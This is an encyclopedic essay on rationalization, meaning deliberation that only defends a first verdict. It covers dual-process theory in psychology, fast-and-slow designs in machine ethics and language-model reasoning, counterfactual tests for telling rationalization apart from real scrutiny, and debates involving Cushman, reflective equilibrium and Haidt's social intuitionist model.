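# Slow Deliberation That Only Rationalizes the Fast System's First Verdict

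## Fast verdicts, slow deliberation and how one hands over to the other

Rationalization is deliberation that finds reasons for a conclusion already reached, whether or not the conclusion is right. For example, someone reacts immediately to a question, thinks it over, and finds arguments for the first reaction. A machine that makes a quick judgment and then works through explicit steps could do much the same. This matters most where designers or institutions rely on the deliberation as a safeguard, because deliberation that could not have changed the answer raises confidence in it without making it more accurate.

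Psychologists describe the two stages with dual-process theory, a family of theories that goes back to the 1970s. A fast system produces the first verdict without explicit steps, while a slow system works through steps and takes time and effort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the pair famous as "System 1" and "System 2". A standard problem shows the difference. A player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it offers only a 9% chance of winning and the small tray offers 10%.

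Speed only roughly distinguishes fast from slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define slow thinking by its use of working memory (the small store that keeps information in mind while a person uses it) and its capacity to simulate hypothetical situations. Fast processes run automatically once triggered. Evans and Stanovich consider the other features that textbooks list, including speed, to be common correlates. They also reject the belief that fast thinking causes all errors and slow thinking produces all correct answers. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* applies this warning to ethics, arguing that it would be a mistake to conclude that utilitarian judgments, which favor the best total outcome, are correct because a well-known theory assigns them to the slow system.

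Some psychologists deny that there are two kinds of process and explain the same results with one kind that varies by degree. Rationalization is possible on either view, since an early answer can bias later thinking. The order of events matters more. Evans and Stanovich favor a "default-interventionist" design, in which the fast system supplies a default answer and the slow system may or may not step in. In rival theories, both systems run in parallel from the start. Only the default-interventionist design has deliberation always begin after a verdict has been reached.

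### What starts deliberation

Something has to determine when the slow system steps in. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that it is circular to say the slow system intervenes when it disagrees with the fast one, because it must already have deliberated to reach an answer that disagrees. Adding a third system to compare the two answers does not help, because that system also needs the slow answer first. Running both systems all the time avoids the circle, but it wastes effort on easy questions, and a fast system that has to wait for the slow one is no longer fast. Outside feedback, when there is any, can also start deliberation.

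De Neys places the trigger inside the fast system. His proposal is that the fast system often produces more than one intuition. An adult who has practiced fractions for years may feel the pull of the ratio as well as the pull of the nine red marbles, without working anything out. Some of his evidence comes from two-response experiments, in which people answer under time pressure and then again at leisure. When two intuitions conflict and neither clearly dominates, deliberation starts. He offers a simple measure of the uncertainty:

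U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

I1 and I2 are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1, and deliberation begins when U reaches a threshold. If "large tray" has strength 0.7 and "small tray" 0.6, then U = 0.9. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.2, then U = 0.3. De Neys gives no figure for the threshold, but if it were 0.8, a person would deliberate in the first case and answer without deliberating in the second. A lone intuition of strength 0.8 gives U = 0.2. With no intuition, U = 1, and the person has to deliberate to get any answer.

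De Neys calls the formula for uncertainty (U) "most likely an oversimplification". It gives two hunches of strength 0.1 the same maximal uncertainty as two convictions of strength 0.9, and it seems odd to put equal effort into both. Multiplying U by the two strengths would give 0.01 for the hunches and 0.81 for the convictions. De Neys leaves the choice between such versions to future experiments, so the formula is best read as a precise but provisional statement of an idea.

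Once the slow system is running, it may suppress an intuition, calculate a new answer by rule, or look for an argument that supports an existing intuition. De Neys holds that in each case it works on what the fast system has represented, strengthening or weakening the intuitions there or adding a new one. Deliberation stops when uncertainty (U) falls back below the threshold.

This part of the model bears most on rationalization, because deliberation starts from the same intuitions it is supposed to check. Someone who begins to deliberate about the trays already has two candidates in mind, with one ahead, and the nine red marbles that put it ahead are still the most vivid fact available. An option that neither intuition represents has to come from deliberation itself. The stopping rule doesn't prevent rationalization either, because the formula for U doesn't distinguish sound arguments from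 poor ones. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 again and a threshold of 0.8, a poor argument that raises the large tray's strength to 0.9 lowers U to 0.7 and ends deliberation. A sound argument that raises the small tray's strength to 0.95 also ends it, at U = 0.75.

De Neys also describes the opposite case, in which a person looks for a justification of the stronger intuition but fails to find one, and the intuition weakens. If its strength drops from 0.7 to 0.62, U rises to 0.98 and deliberation continues. So trying to defend the first verdict can undermine it. How often that happens presumably depends on how easily people find something they will accept as a reason.

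### The same design in machines

Designers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision making into software and robots, have long had a choice between learning from examples and applying stated principles. Learning lets a system respond quickly to varied situations, but the system picks up the prejudices in its examples and often cannot justify its output. A system that applies principles can show its reasons, but it tends to be rigid and needs time to work out consequences. Wallach, Franklin and Allen argue in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* that machines will eventually need both, with top-down principles used to evaluate the choices that learned values suggest. In a default-interventionist version of this hybrid, the system first makes a learned judgment, and a slow stage applies the principles only if a trigger such as low confidence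 activates it.

Wallach and colleagues base their own proposal on LIDA, a software model of human cognition. In LIDA, small specialized processes compete to bring things to the system's attention. A "proposer" puts forward an action and a timer starts. If the timer runs out without an objection, LIDA will most likely carry out the action. An "objector" stops and resets the timer, and a "supporter" or a rival proposal starts it again. Each round allows slightly less time, so the exchange eventually ends. Objections therefore prolong deliberation, and a bad proposal that provokes none goes through quickly. Parts of the design had not yet been built, and Wallach and colleagues said that no existing computer could make sophisticated moral decisions.

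Recent work on AI still distinguishes between fast and slow processes. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for artificial agents in moral dilemmas, suggests that building both into agents may make their moral reasoning more sensitive to context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, uses the distinction to classify theories of human moral judgment, with rationalists holding that such judgment is mostly slow and intuitionists that it is mostly fast.

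Better evidence that a trigger can help comes from outside ethics. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested a system called SOFAI on finding routes across a grid with hidden penalties. A fast solver proposes each move from past experience, and a separate module evaluates the proposal and decides whether to call a slow solver. The best version scored higher than either solver alone. Over 500 routes on each of 10 grids, it averaged −121 and took 70 milliseconds per route, compared with −208 and 236 milliseconds for the slow solver and −453 and about 1 millisecond for the fast one. But a moral adviser may lack two of SOFAI's advantages. SOFAI can learn from the grid's penalties which solver did well, and its slow solver considers all the available moves instead of starting from the one the fast solver proposed.

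Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, reverses the order of training. A slow model weighs arguments from several moral theories and teaches its decisions to a fast model, which approximates them when time is short. The fast model cannot give reasons, but the slow one can "reconstruct the reasoning behind each decision" afterwards. This is harmless as long as the fast model has copied the slow one well. Where it has not, the slow model is explaining a decision it would not have made, and it could either report the discrepancy or argue for the fast model's decision. Yaacov presents the architecture as a blueprint with many choices open, and this one would need settling before anyone relied on the explanations.

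### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Yaacov's system would run entirely on language models, programs that generate text one small piece, or token, at a time. A model asked only for a verdict gives one almost at once, but a user can also ask it to write out its steps first, which is called a chain of thought. Because each token depends on the text before it, these steps can change the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In Deliberative Alignment, for example, developers train a model to reason in writing about the user's request and a set of policy guidelines before it responds. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues class language models as fast solvers and chain of thought as a slow method. The parallel with people is loose, since a single network can write both the quick verdict and the chain. But if the verdict is already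 in the text when the chain begins, it is part of the input to every step, so De Neys's claim about people applies almost literally to the model.

A designer can try to avoid this by having the model choose its method before it gives any verdict. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) told language models to consider how unusual and serious a case was, then either apply a rule or simulate a negotiation among the people affected. In the hard cases, a common rule conflicted with what would benefit everyone involved. For example, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it could not reach. Models that only applied rules used few tokens but did poorly on the hard cases. Models that always simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most tokens, and models that chose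 between the methods fell in between. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, based on what the parties would agree to in a negotiation, so the near-perfect scores mainly show that models can carry out the procedure when told to.

### Deliberation that never starts, and deliberation that only defends

A fast first verdict can survive uncorrected because deliberation never starts. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (2022) attributes this to the effort slow thinking takes, which leaves it less able to counter the biases of fast thinking. In De Neys's terms, one intuition is so much stronger than the others that uncertainty (U) never reaches the threshold for deliberation. Triggers based on confidence have a similar weakness, because answers that come to mind easily tend to feel right even when they are wrong.

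A wrong fast verdict can also survive when deliberation starts but only defends it. This is rationalization, and it needs a different remedy from deliberation that never starts. Designers can make deliberation start more often by lowering the threshold for it. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues made SOFAI as averse to risk as its settings allowed, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and violated constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per route. That gain required a slow solver that would choose differently when the fast one was wrong. If the slow stage only defends the fast verdict, a lower threshold produces the same errors with longer justifications. Rationalization may also be harder for an observer to spot than a failure to deliberate, because a reasoner who has spent time and listed considerations appears to have been careful.

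Suppose a donor has given a charity $50,000 on condition that the money pays for a school library. A flood then leaves nearby families without shelter, and the charity's director asks an advisory system whether the charity may spend the money on emergency housing. The fast stage, which has learned from thousands of earlier judgments about gifts and promises, returns "not permissible" with 80% confidence. This is below the 90% threshold the designers set, so the slow stage starts. Its principles include keeping promises to donors, preventing serious harm, and asking what the donor would agree to.

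If the remaining 20% counts as the strength of "permissible", U is 1 − |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.4, and the 90% trigger corresponds to a threshold of 0.2. The match is rough because De Neys's strengths are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The slow stage might ask for the exact terms of the gift, or whether anyone can reach the donor, who could well say yes. Or it might start from "not permissible", write three paragraphs about donors' wishes and the trust of future donors, and return the same verdict at 95%. U would then be 0.1 and deliberation would stop. Even if every sentence in those paragraphs were true, the director could not tell from them whether a letter from the donor allowing emergency use would have changed the verdict.

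## What separates rationalization from scrutiny

The charity's director could learn more by running the advisory system again on the same case, but changing the fast stage's verdict from "not permissible" to "permissible" before the slow stage begins. Suppose the slow stage now writes three paragraphs about families without shelter and returns "permissible" at 95%. Since only the first verdict was changed, it must have caused the different answer, unless the system's answers vary at random.

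We can therefore define deliberation as rationalization to the extent that its final verdict and reasons change to match the first verdict when someone changes that verdict but not the case. The test suits ethics because it doesn't require agreement about the right answer. Emergency housing cannot be both permissible and impermissible on the same facts, so a system that reaches both conclusions has made a mistake, whichever answer is correct.

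A system can pass this test without scrutinizing anything, though. A slow stage that rejects every request would return "not permissible" from both starting points. The director therefore needs another comparison, in which the first verdict stays the same and a relevant fact changes, such as the arrival of a letter in which the donor allows emergency use. Suppose that the spending is wrong without the letter and permissible with it. The final verdicts would then look like this:

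| Donor's letter | First verdict | Rationalization | Scrutiny | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| None | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| Allows emergency use | Not permissible | Not permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Allows emergency use | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |

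Actual reasoners fall between these extremes, and some dependence on the first verdict is sensible. If the fast stage is right 80% of the time and the slow stage would be right only 70% of the time on its own, a slow stage that ignored the first verdict would make the whole system less accurate. The first verdict is evidence and may reasonably decide a close case, but it should not outweigh a letter from the donor.

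Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar test on people. They asked 160 volunteers in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had wanted to forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to have wanted to permit it. When participants read the altered answers aloud and explained them, they corrected slightly less than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Participants with strong opinions caught more of the reversals, but even where they had chosen an end point of the scale, they missed 31%.

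The experiment shows that people can give reasons to support an answer they only believe they gave. It shows less about final verdicts, because the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, not reconsider them.

### Causes, motives and the first verdict

Philosophers have more often defined rationalization by what drives it. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What Is Rationalization*, compares a "goal" account, on which people rationalize when they reason in order to justify something, with a "predetermination" account, on which they rationalize when non-moral influences would have led them to approve of something almost regardless of how good the reasons were. Someone who thinks about asking a coworker on a date mainly in the hope of concluding that it is fine, but is ready to drop the idea if it is not, fits only the goal account. The predetermination account instead covers someone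 who sincerely wants to reject any wrongful act of revolution but is so enchanted by revolution that they approve of nearly all such acts. Schwitzgebel thinks the revolutionary is the better example of rationalization, which favors the predetermination account. That account is close to the counterfactual test.

Schwitzgebel (2015) proposed in *A Theory of Rationalization* that people rationalize a belief when its causes are very different from the grounds they come to accept for it. One of his examples is a 19th-century slave-owner who becomes a philosophy professor. As his education proceeds, he replaces his defenses of slavery with more sophisticated ones, but his conclusion doesn't change.

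Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, add that whatever made the person favor the conclusion must also bias the search for reasons. In their main example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that he is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers, and that everyone keeps extra change. She would have condemned a stranger for doing the same. They suggest asking whether Dana would have been just as confident without these reasons, and whether the reasons would have satisfied her if she had not wanted the money. They treat the answers as symptoms of rationalization, not as a definition, because a determined rationalizer may fail to find a plausible argument or may happen upon a good one.

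Their account requires something like self-interest. A definition based on the first verdict doesn't require a motive, so it also covers a program that gains nothing from its answer and a person who sticks with whatever came to mind first. Under that definition, motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a particular conclusion biases the thinking, is one common cause of rationalization among several.

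Under this definition, holding the case fixed includes holding the reader's background knowledge fixed. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study, published by an ice cream manufacturers' group, which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. Readers who expect flaws and accept modest evidence of them are not rationalizing, because they have good reason to be suspicious. A reader who began with a favorable impression but knew who had published the study should end up about equally wary.

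### Neighboring errors and honest justification

Anchoring and confirmation bias both resemble rationalization. In anchoring, an initial figure shifts a later estimate toward it, sometimes even when people know the figure is irrelevant. If the director hears a suggestion that the charity could redirect $5,000 of the gift and then settles on $8,000, the suggestion may have influenced the amount without determining it, and without anyone making an argument. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. People often rationalize this way, but a person can search one-sidedly and still accept the first strong objection. A rationalizer may instead list the arguments on both sides fairly and then judge every opposing one weak.

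Confabulation is a sincere but false account of why one did something. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people choose between two options and secretly receive the one they rejected. Many don't notice the swap, explain why they chose the option they received, and even come to like it more. They are mistaken about the cause of a past choice, while rationalization concerns whether a verdict is right. A director who truthfully said, "I refused because the rule about donors came to mind," and then defended that refusal against all objections would be rationalizing without confabulating.

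Deception differs from rationalization because the speaker knows they don't accept the reasons they give. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies because a rationalizer must believe the justification, at least weakly and for a time. A director who wants to avoid paperwork but cites the donor's wishes to the board is lying, and may still have deliberated well in private.

Honest justification is the hardest to tell apart from rationalization because it also begins with a conclusion. A reader's comment on *A Theory of Rationalization* describes a mathematician who believes a claim on a hunch, looks for an argument, and finds a good one. Her hunch caused the belief, but she cites the argument, so she seems to meet Schwitzgebel's definition of rationalization. He answers a similar objection by saying that once a person finds a justification compelling, it also becomes a cause of the belief.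 The counterfactual test shows more directly that she isn't rationalizing. If her hunch had been that the claim was false, she would have looked for a disproof and not found one that survived checking.

Starting from a conclusion is therefore harmless if the search for reasons can fail when the conclusion is wrong. A proof has to pass strict checks, but few moral arguments do. A director who defends a sound intuition about promises may be doing what the mathematician did, but will find that much harder to show.

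### Unfaithful reasoning and uncritical reasoning

Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Schwitzgebel and Ellis include unfaithfulness in their definition of rationalization, since a rationalizer's stated reasons leave out the factor that guided the search for them. But deliberation can be faithful and still uncritical. Suppose the slow stage writes that the first verdict was "not permissible", that it was instructed to defend first verdicts, and that it has found three considerations in favor. This record would be accurate, even though the deliberation could never have changed the answer.

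Deliberation can also be critical and unfaithful. Suppose the slow stage compares the gift with dozens of similar ones and overturns the first verdict because nearly every donor agreed to emergency use when asked. It then writes an explanation that mentions only preventing serious harm. The explanation is wrong, but the deliberation behind it could correct an error. So experiments on the faithfulness of language models' written reasoning test whether the text is a reliable record, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether the reasoning could have overturned a wrong answer.

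### How deliberation can lower accuracy

The value of deliberation depends on which first verdicts it overturns. The calculation here is an illustration with invented rates and does not come from any study. Let p be the share of first verdicts that are right on a set of yes-or-no questions. Deliberation overturns a share a of the right verdicts and a share b of the wrong ones. Final accuracy is then

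p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

This exceeds p only if b/a > p/(1 − p). With p = 0.8, deliberation must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one.

Suppose deliberation overturns 2% of right first verdicts and 5% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 first verdicts are right, deliberation makes 16 of those wrong and corrects 10 of the other 200. That leaves 794 right answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.4%. Deliberation that only rationalized the first verdicts would have kept all 800. The slow system is more likely to overturn a wrong verdict than a right one, but not by enough to offset the larger number of right verdicts it can overturn.

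Deliberation can improve accuracy if it starts only in uncertain cases. If first verdicts in those cases are right 60% of the time, the required ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, and the same rates of 2% and 5% raise accuracy from 0.6 to 0.608. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny. A slow system may be working well even if it rarely overturns a very accurate fast one, and overturning many verdicts may lower accuracy.

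The rates also measure how closely final verdicts follow first ones. With the figures above, deliberation ends at the right answer 98% of the time if it starts there, and 5% of the time if it starts from the wrong one. The gap is 93 percentage points, where 100 would mean that deliberation always rationalized the first verdict and zero that it ignored it. To measure the gap properly, an experimenter has to try both starting verdicts on the same cases, because the cases a fast system gets wrong are probably harder.

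### How much confidence supporting reasons deserve

Rationalization can also distort confidence while leaving every verdict in place. In another invented example, a reasoner has 80% confidence in a first verdict, and such verdicts are in fact right 80% of the time. The reasoner looks for supporting reasons and finds some. A skilled arguer nearly always will, so suppose that the search succeeds 95% of the time when the verdict is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new confidence:

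(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81

Finding the reasons should hardly have changed confidence in the verdict. But a reasoner who treats them as five times more likely to be found when the verdict is right than when it is wrong turns odds of 4 to 1 into 20 to 1 and reports 95% confidence, as the charity's advisory system did. Over 1,000 such cases, the search would find reasons 940 times, and 180 of those verdicts would be wrong. Someone who trusted the reported 95% would expect only 47 errors.

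Failure to find reasons would be more informative. It would happen in 40 cases with a right verdict and 20 with a wrong one, so confidence should fall from 80% to 67%. Supporting reasons would deserve the fivefold weight only if the search succeeded for 19% of wrong verdicts instead of 90%. A reasoner can roughly estimate this rate by trying to argue for the opposite verdict and seeing how easily the reasons come.

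### Cushman's defense of rationalization

Rationalization may still help people learn from their own behavior, as the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Cushman uses the word in a slightly different sense, in which a person acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them.

1. Instincts, social norms and habits influence what people do, and none of them works by calculating which action would best satisfy a person's desires.
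2. Natural selection, cultural evolution and past rewards have shaped these influences, so the resulting actions tend to be beneficial and carry information about the world.
3. A person's explicit beliefs and desires may lack that information.
4. By working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action rational, a person can recover some of it.

Cushman concludes that adopting these beliefs and desires improves later reasoning on average, even though they did not cause the action. Suppose someone recoils from a snake by instinct and has never heard that many snakes are venomous. To explain her reaction, she infers that snakes are dangerous. That belief did not make her recoil, but it is true, and she can now use it in planning. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

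She could also have supposed that snakes shoot crossbows. To explain why people usually do better than this, Cushman compares rationalization to a Bayesian inference:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Either belief would make recoiling rational, so the first term to the right of the symbol is equal for both. The last term is how plausible the beliefs and desires were beforehand, and it nearly rules out the belief about crossbows. Cushman claims only that simpler mental processes may approximate this calculation, not that people carry it out.

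In his commentary *Rational rationalization and System 2*, De Neys welcomes the argument because it might solve a puzzle for dual-process theory. Psychologists tend to describe rationalization as pointless excuse-making that is also slow and effortful, yet people usually avoid effort that brings them nothing. De Neys cites two-response experiments on reasoning problems, in which people who reason well are often right the first time but struggle to say why until they have deliberated. He suggests that they deliberate to justify their intuition rather than correct it, and that an explicit argument helps them persuade others.

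By the counterfactual test, many of these people are closer to the mathematician with a hunch than to Dana. They can check the solution to a reasoning problem, and an argument for a wrong answer should fail when they check it. But De Neys also notes that people with wrong intuitions readily find reasons for them, so the benefit he describes depends on whether the reasoner or someone else checks the argument.

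### Objections to Cushman

Ellis and Schwitzgebel, in their commentary, object that Cushman has explained an unusual form of rationalization. Dana reasons before she walks away with the money, and uses her reasons to give herself permission. It is hard to see what useful information she extracts from wanting $19. They also describe a social harm. When people give their real reasons, others can change their minds by refuting those reasons, but people who rationalize answer each refutation with a new reason and never discuss what actually sustains the belief.

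Other critics doubt that the actions people rationalize are reliable enough to learn from. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that the benefit of rationalization varies by domain. Driving gives frequent feedback, so a driver's habits probably contain good information. But people save for retirement only once, and an employee who copies older colleagues' low savings may not notice that they have more generous pensions. D'Cruz distinguishes rationalization that extracts information from rationalization that starts from wishful thinking, as when a scientist decides that her critics cannot grasp her originality. Such false beliefs lead to worse plans.

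Researchers also disagree about what rationalization is for. Altay and Mercier think it mainly protects people's reputations. They cite a study in which having to justify a choice made Hong Kong participants more likely to pick a compromise option and US participants less likely, in line with what each culture approves of. Thomas and Sarnecka suggest its main advantage is making people more predictable, and so more attractive, as partners. They add that it sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. If either view is right, a rationalization could serve its purpose without being true.

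Dahl and Waltzer dispute the assumption that rationalization is common. They asked people whether it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others. In one study 81% said yes, and nearly half of them explained that the victim was not involved in the situation. In a second study, where the person had tried to kill the five, only 27% said that pushing him would be wrong. Verdicts therefore changed when a fact that people had cited as a reason changed, which is the pattern the comparison with the donor's letter is meant to detect. But a quick intuition could also respond to that fact, so the result does not show that deliberation caused the change.

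In reply, Cushman accepts a distinction between "self-serving" rationalization, which makes a person's conduct look good, and "self-benefitting" rationalization, which extracts information from it. The two might share a mental mechanism. Cushman adds that laboratory studies probably understate the self-benefitting kind, because experimenters trick people into arbitrary choices that offer nothing worth learning.

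Even if all of Cushman's premises hold, they don't justify treating a rationalization as new evidence for the verdict it explains. Suppose the charity's fast stage has learned from thousands of earlier judgments that donors resent changes made without their knowledge. The slow stage might work backward from "not permissible" to that principle and use it well in other cases, for example by advising charities to contact donors early. But because the principle came from the verdict, it isn't independent support for it. If the system raises its confidence from 80% to 95% on that basis, it has counted the same evidence twice.

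### Reflective equilibrium

Cushman cites reflective equilibrium as another way to move information from intuition into explicit thought. The philosopher John Rawls developed it as a method for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, it starts from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgments and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they agree.

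In the charity case, the rule "always keep promises to donors" fits the first verdict but conflicts with the judgment that a charity may break a trivial restriction to save a life. The director might replace the rule with "do what the donor would agree to", which could then overturn the first verdict.

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) objects that the method treats intuitions as data when some of them deserve no weight. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Some philosophers have proposed that pushing is wrong because it uses the stranger merely as a means. Yet most people would also divert the trolley onto a loop of track where a stranger's body would stop it, which also uses him merely as a means.

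Singer favors a psychological explanation of our intuitions about the trolley cases. Drawing on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene and colleagues, he suggests that the thought of close-range violence provokes an emotional response that evolved in small groups, and that the thought of throwing a switch does not. He therefore sees no point in looking for a principle that would justify both intuitions. He also accepts Jonathan Haidt's view that everyday moral reasoning mostly defends intuitions, as a lawyer defends a client. On this view, philosophers who try to fit principles to the trolley cases are also defending their intuitions, but more carefully.

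Defenders reply that this is true only of a narrow version of the method, which permits minor changes to the initial judgments. Rawls favored a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and evolutionary biology. He called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". In the wide version, Singer's evolutionary argument can count against the footbridge intuition.

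Singer anticipates the reply. He doesn't object to a method that could reject all ordinary moral beliefs, but he considers it "close to vacuous" because the intuitions then do little to determine the result. His own approach also relies on a starting judgment, however, that five deaths are worse than one, which he says may be a "rational intuition" and not a product of evolution. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* uses neuroscientific research to argue that intuitions should have a modest role, but that there is no need to reject reflective equilibrium wholesale.

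Wide reflective equilibrium also has a rule against the double counting that makes rationalization persuasive. Norman Daniels, one of its main defenders, holds that background theories should not depend on the same judgments as the principles they support. If the advisory system believes that redirected gifts destroy donors' trust only because it has already judged redirecting gifts to be wrong, the belief adds no support for that judgment. A survey of donors would provide independent evidence.

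Without such a rule, agreement among a person's beliefs is weak evidence of scrutiny, since a persistent rationalizer could also end up with principles and judgments that fit together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get a community of agents to settle on a small number of shared equilibria. People can therefore follow the method to the end and still disagree. Some philosophers would also let initial judgments keep a weak priority throughout, which gives the starting point more influence. The director would learn more from two deliberations that began with opposite verdicts and reached the same principle than from one whose conclusions all supported each other.

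## The lawyer model of moral reasoning

A brother and sister, Julie and Mark, are traveling in France and decide to have sex once. She takes birth control pills, he uses a condom, they both enjoy it, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. Most people who hear this story say at once that it was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying they know it was wrong but can't explain why.

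Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, uses the story to introduce his social intuitionist model, in which quick intuitions cause most moral verdicts and reasoning follows. Haidt thinks that someone who has to justify a moral verdict is like a lawyer building a case for a client, whereas earlier psychologists had pictured people as judges who weigh harm and fairness before they rule. The lawyer comparison fits the definition of rationalization well, since the same lawyer would have argued the opposite case if the other side had hired them.

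The model describes how people judge, not how they should. Haidt accepts that moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy. He also calls the model only a plausible alternative to older theories, because much of his evidence comes from research on other kinds of judgment. He claims that private reasoning usually starts after the verdict and that it seldom overturns the verdict, and these two claims need different evidence.

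### The six links

In Haidt's terms, the fast system produces moral intuitions, which appear suddenly in consciousness as verdicts of good or bad, and the slow system does the moral reasoning. Six links connect the two, some within one person and some between people:

1. An intuition automatically produces a verdict (intuitive judgment).
2. The person searches for arguments that support the verdict (post hoc reasoning).
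3. The person voices those arguments, which may trigger new intuitions in a listener (reasoned persuasion).
4. The verdict influences the listener directly, without any arguments (social persuasion).
5. The person reasons to a different verdict by logic alone and overrides the intuition (reasoned judgment).
6. While thinking, the person has a new intuition that contradicts the old one, for example by imagining how someone else feels (private reflection).

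Suppose a woman complains to a friend that Robert mistreated her. The friend will probably side with her because they are friends, and won't consider what reasons Robert might have had. If Robert is also a friend, the two may argue, each trying to change how the other sees his behavior. Haidt thinks most moral reasoning happens in conversations like this one.

People can correct themselves alone only through reasoned judgment and private reflection, and Haidt expects both to be uncommon. Reasoned judgment happens mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare, and he suggests only philosophers may do it often. Private reflection happens mainly when intuitions conflict. For example, abortion may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus, but acceptable when they think about the woman. The person then builds a case for each side until one side feels right.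 As in De Neys's model, either a poor argument or a sound one can end the deliberation.

Haidt therefore gives reasoning some influence. Four of his six links involve reasoning, and three of those can change a verdict. But he doesn't quantify how rare private correction is, which makes that part of the model hard to refute.

Jonathan Haidt doubts that private reasoning causes moral verdicts, for four reasons: intuition is fast and constantly at work, motives bias reasoning, people construct their justifications after reaching a verdict, and moral behavior depends more on emotion than on reasoning.

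### Whether reasoning can interrupt an intuition

People begin to like or dislike a word, a face or a photograph within a quarter of a second. The impressions they form from five seconds of someone's behavior are almost the same as those they form after watching for much longer. To test whether such feelings affect moral verdicts, Haidt and Wheatley hypnotized participants to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, which was "take" for some and "often" for others. Participants later condemned the behavior in short stories more severely when the story contained their word.

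The hypnosis experiment is good evidence that a gut feeling can make a verdict harsher. But it doesn't show that participants would have kept the harsher verdict if they had stopped to question it.

*Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (Fine, 2006) collects experiments in which people kept an automatic reaction from determining their judgment. In one, Thompson and colleagues exposed participants to words for good or bad personality traits, then asked for their impression of a person. The words influenced most groups' impressions. They did not affect participants who wanted to be accurate, unless those participants also had to keep rehearsing a string of digits. Rehearsing digits interferes only with effortful thinking, so effortful thinking must have been blocking the influence.

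In another experiment, participants listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize described her in less stereotyped terms than the others. They were also slower at a side task of switching off a light bulb, which suggests that they were concentrating on her.

These participants were forming impressions of someone's personality, and the experimenters had given them a reason to be careful. Haidt could reply that his model allows for exceptions under such conditions. But he can't dismiss the experiments as irrelevant to morality, because he relies on similar research on first impressions and stereotypes.

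Fine also cites a brain-imaging study by Greene and colleagues. One of its dilemmas asked whether people hiding from enemy soldiers may smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity than easy ones in a region associated with abstract reasoning, and the activity was greater when participants accepted the sacrifice. This activity might reflect justification after a quick verdict. Fine thinks this unlikely, because nobody had asked for a justification and there is no reason why one verdict should need more justification than the other. The second point is weak, since approving something as shocking as smothering a baby might well take more justification than rejecting it.

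Another objection is that earlier reasoning shapes intuitions, as Pizarro and Bloom (2003) argue in *The intelligence of the moral intuitions*. Fine agrees that a judgment someone once worked out step by step can become automatic. A person who gave up meat after months of thought may later find it repellent at first sight, and a half-hour experiment would record only the quick reaction. But reasoning that changes later intuitions comes too late to correct the current verdict, which is the one that matters in a system that relies on the slow stage to catch errors.

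Fine notes that Haidt still held in 2004 that private reasoning changes verdicts mainly in unusual settings, such as formal interviews about morality, or in unusual people, such as philosophers.

### Motives and emotions

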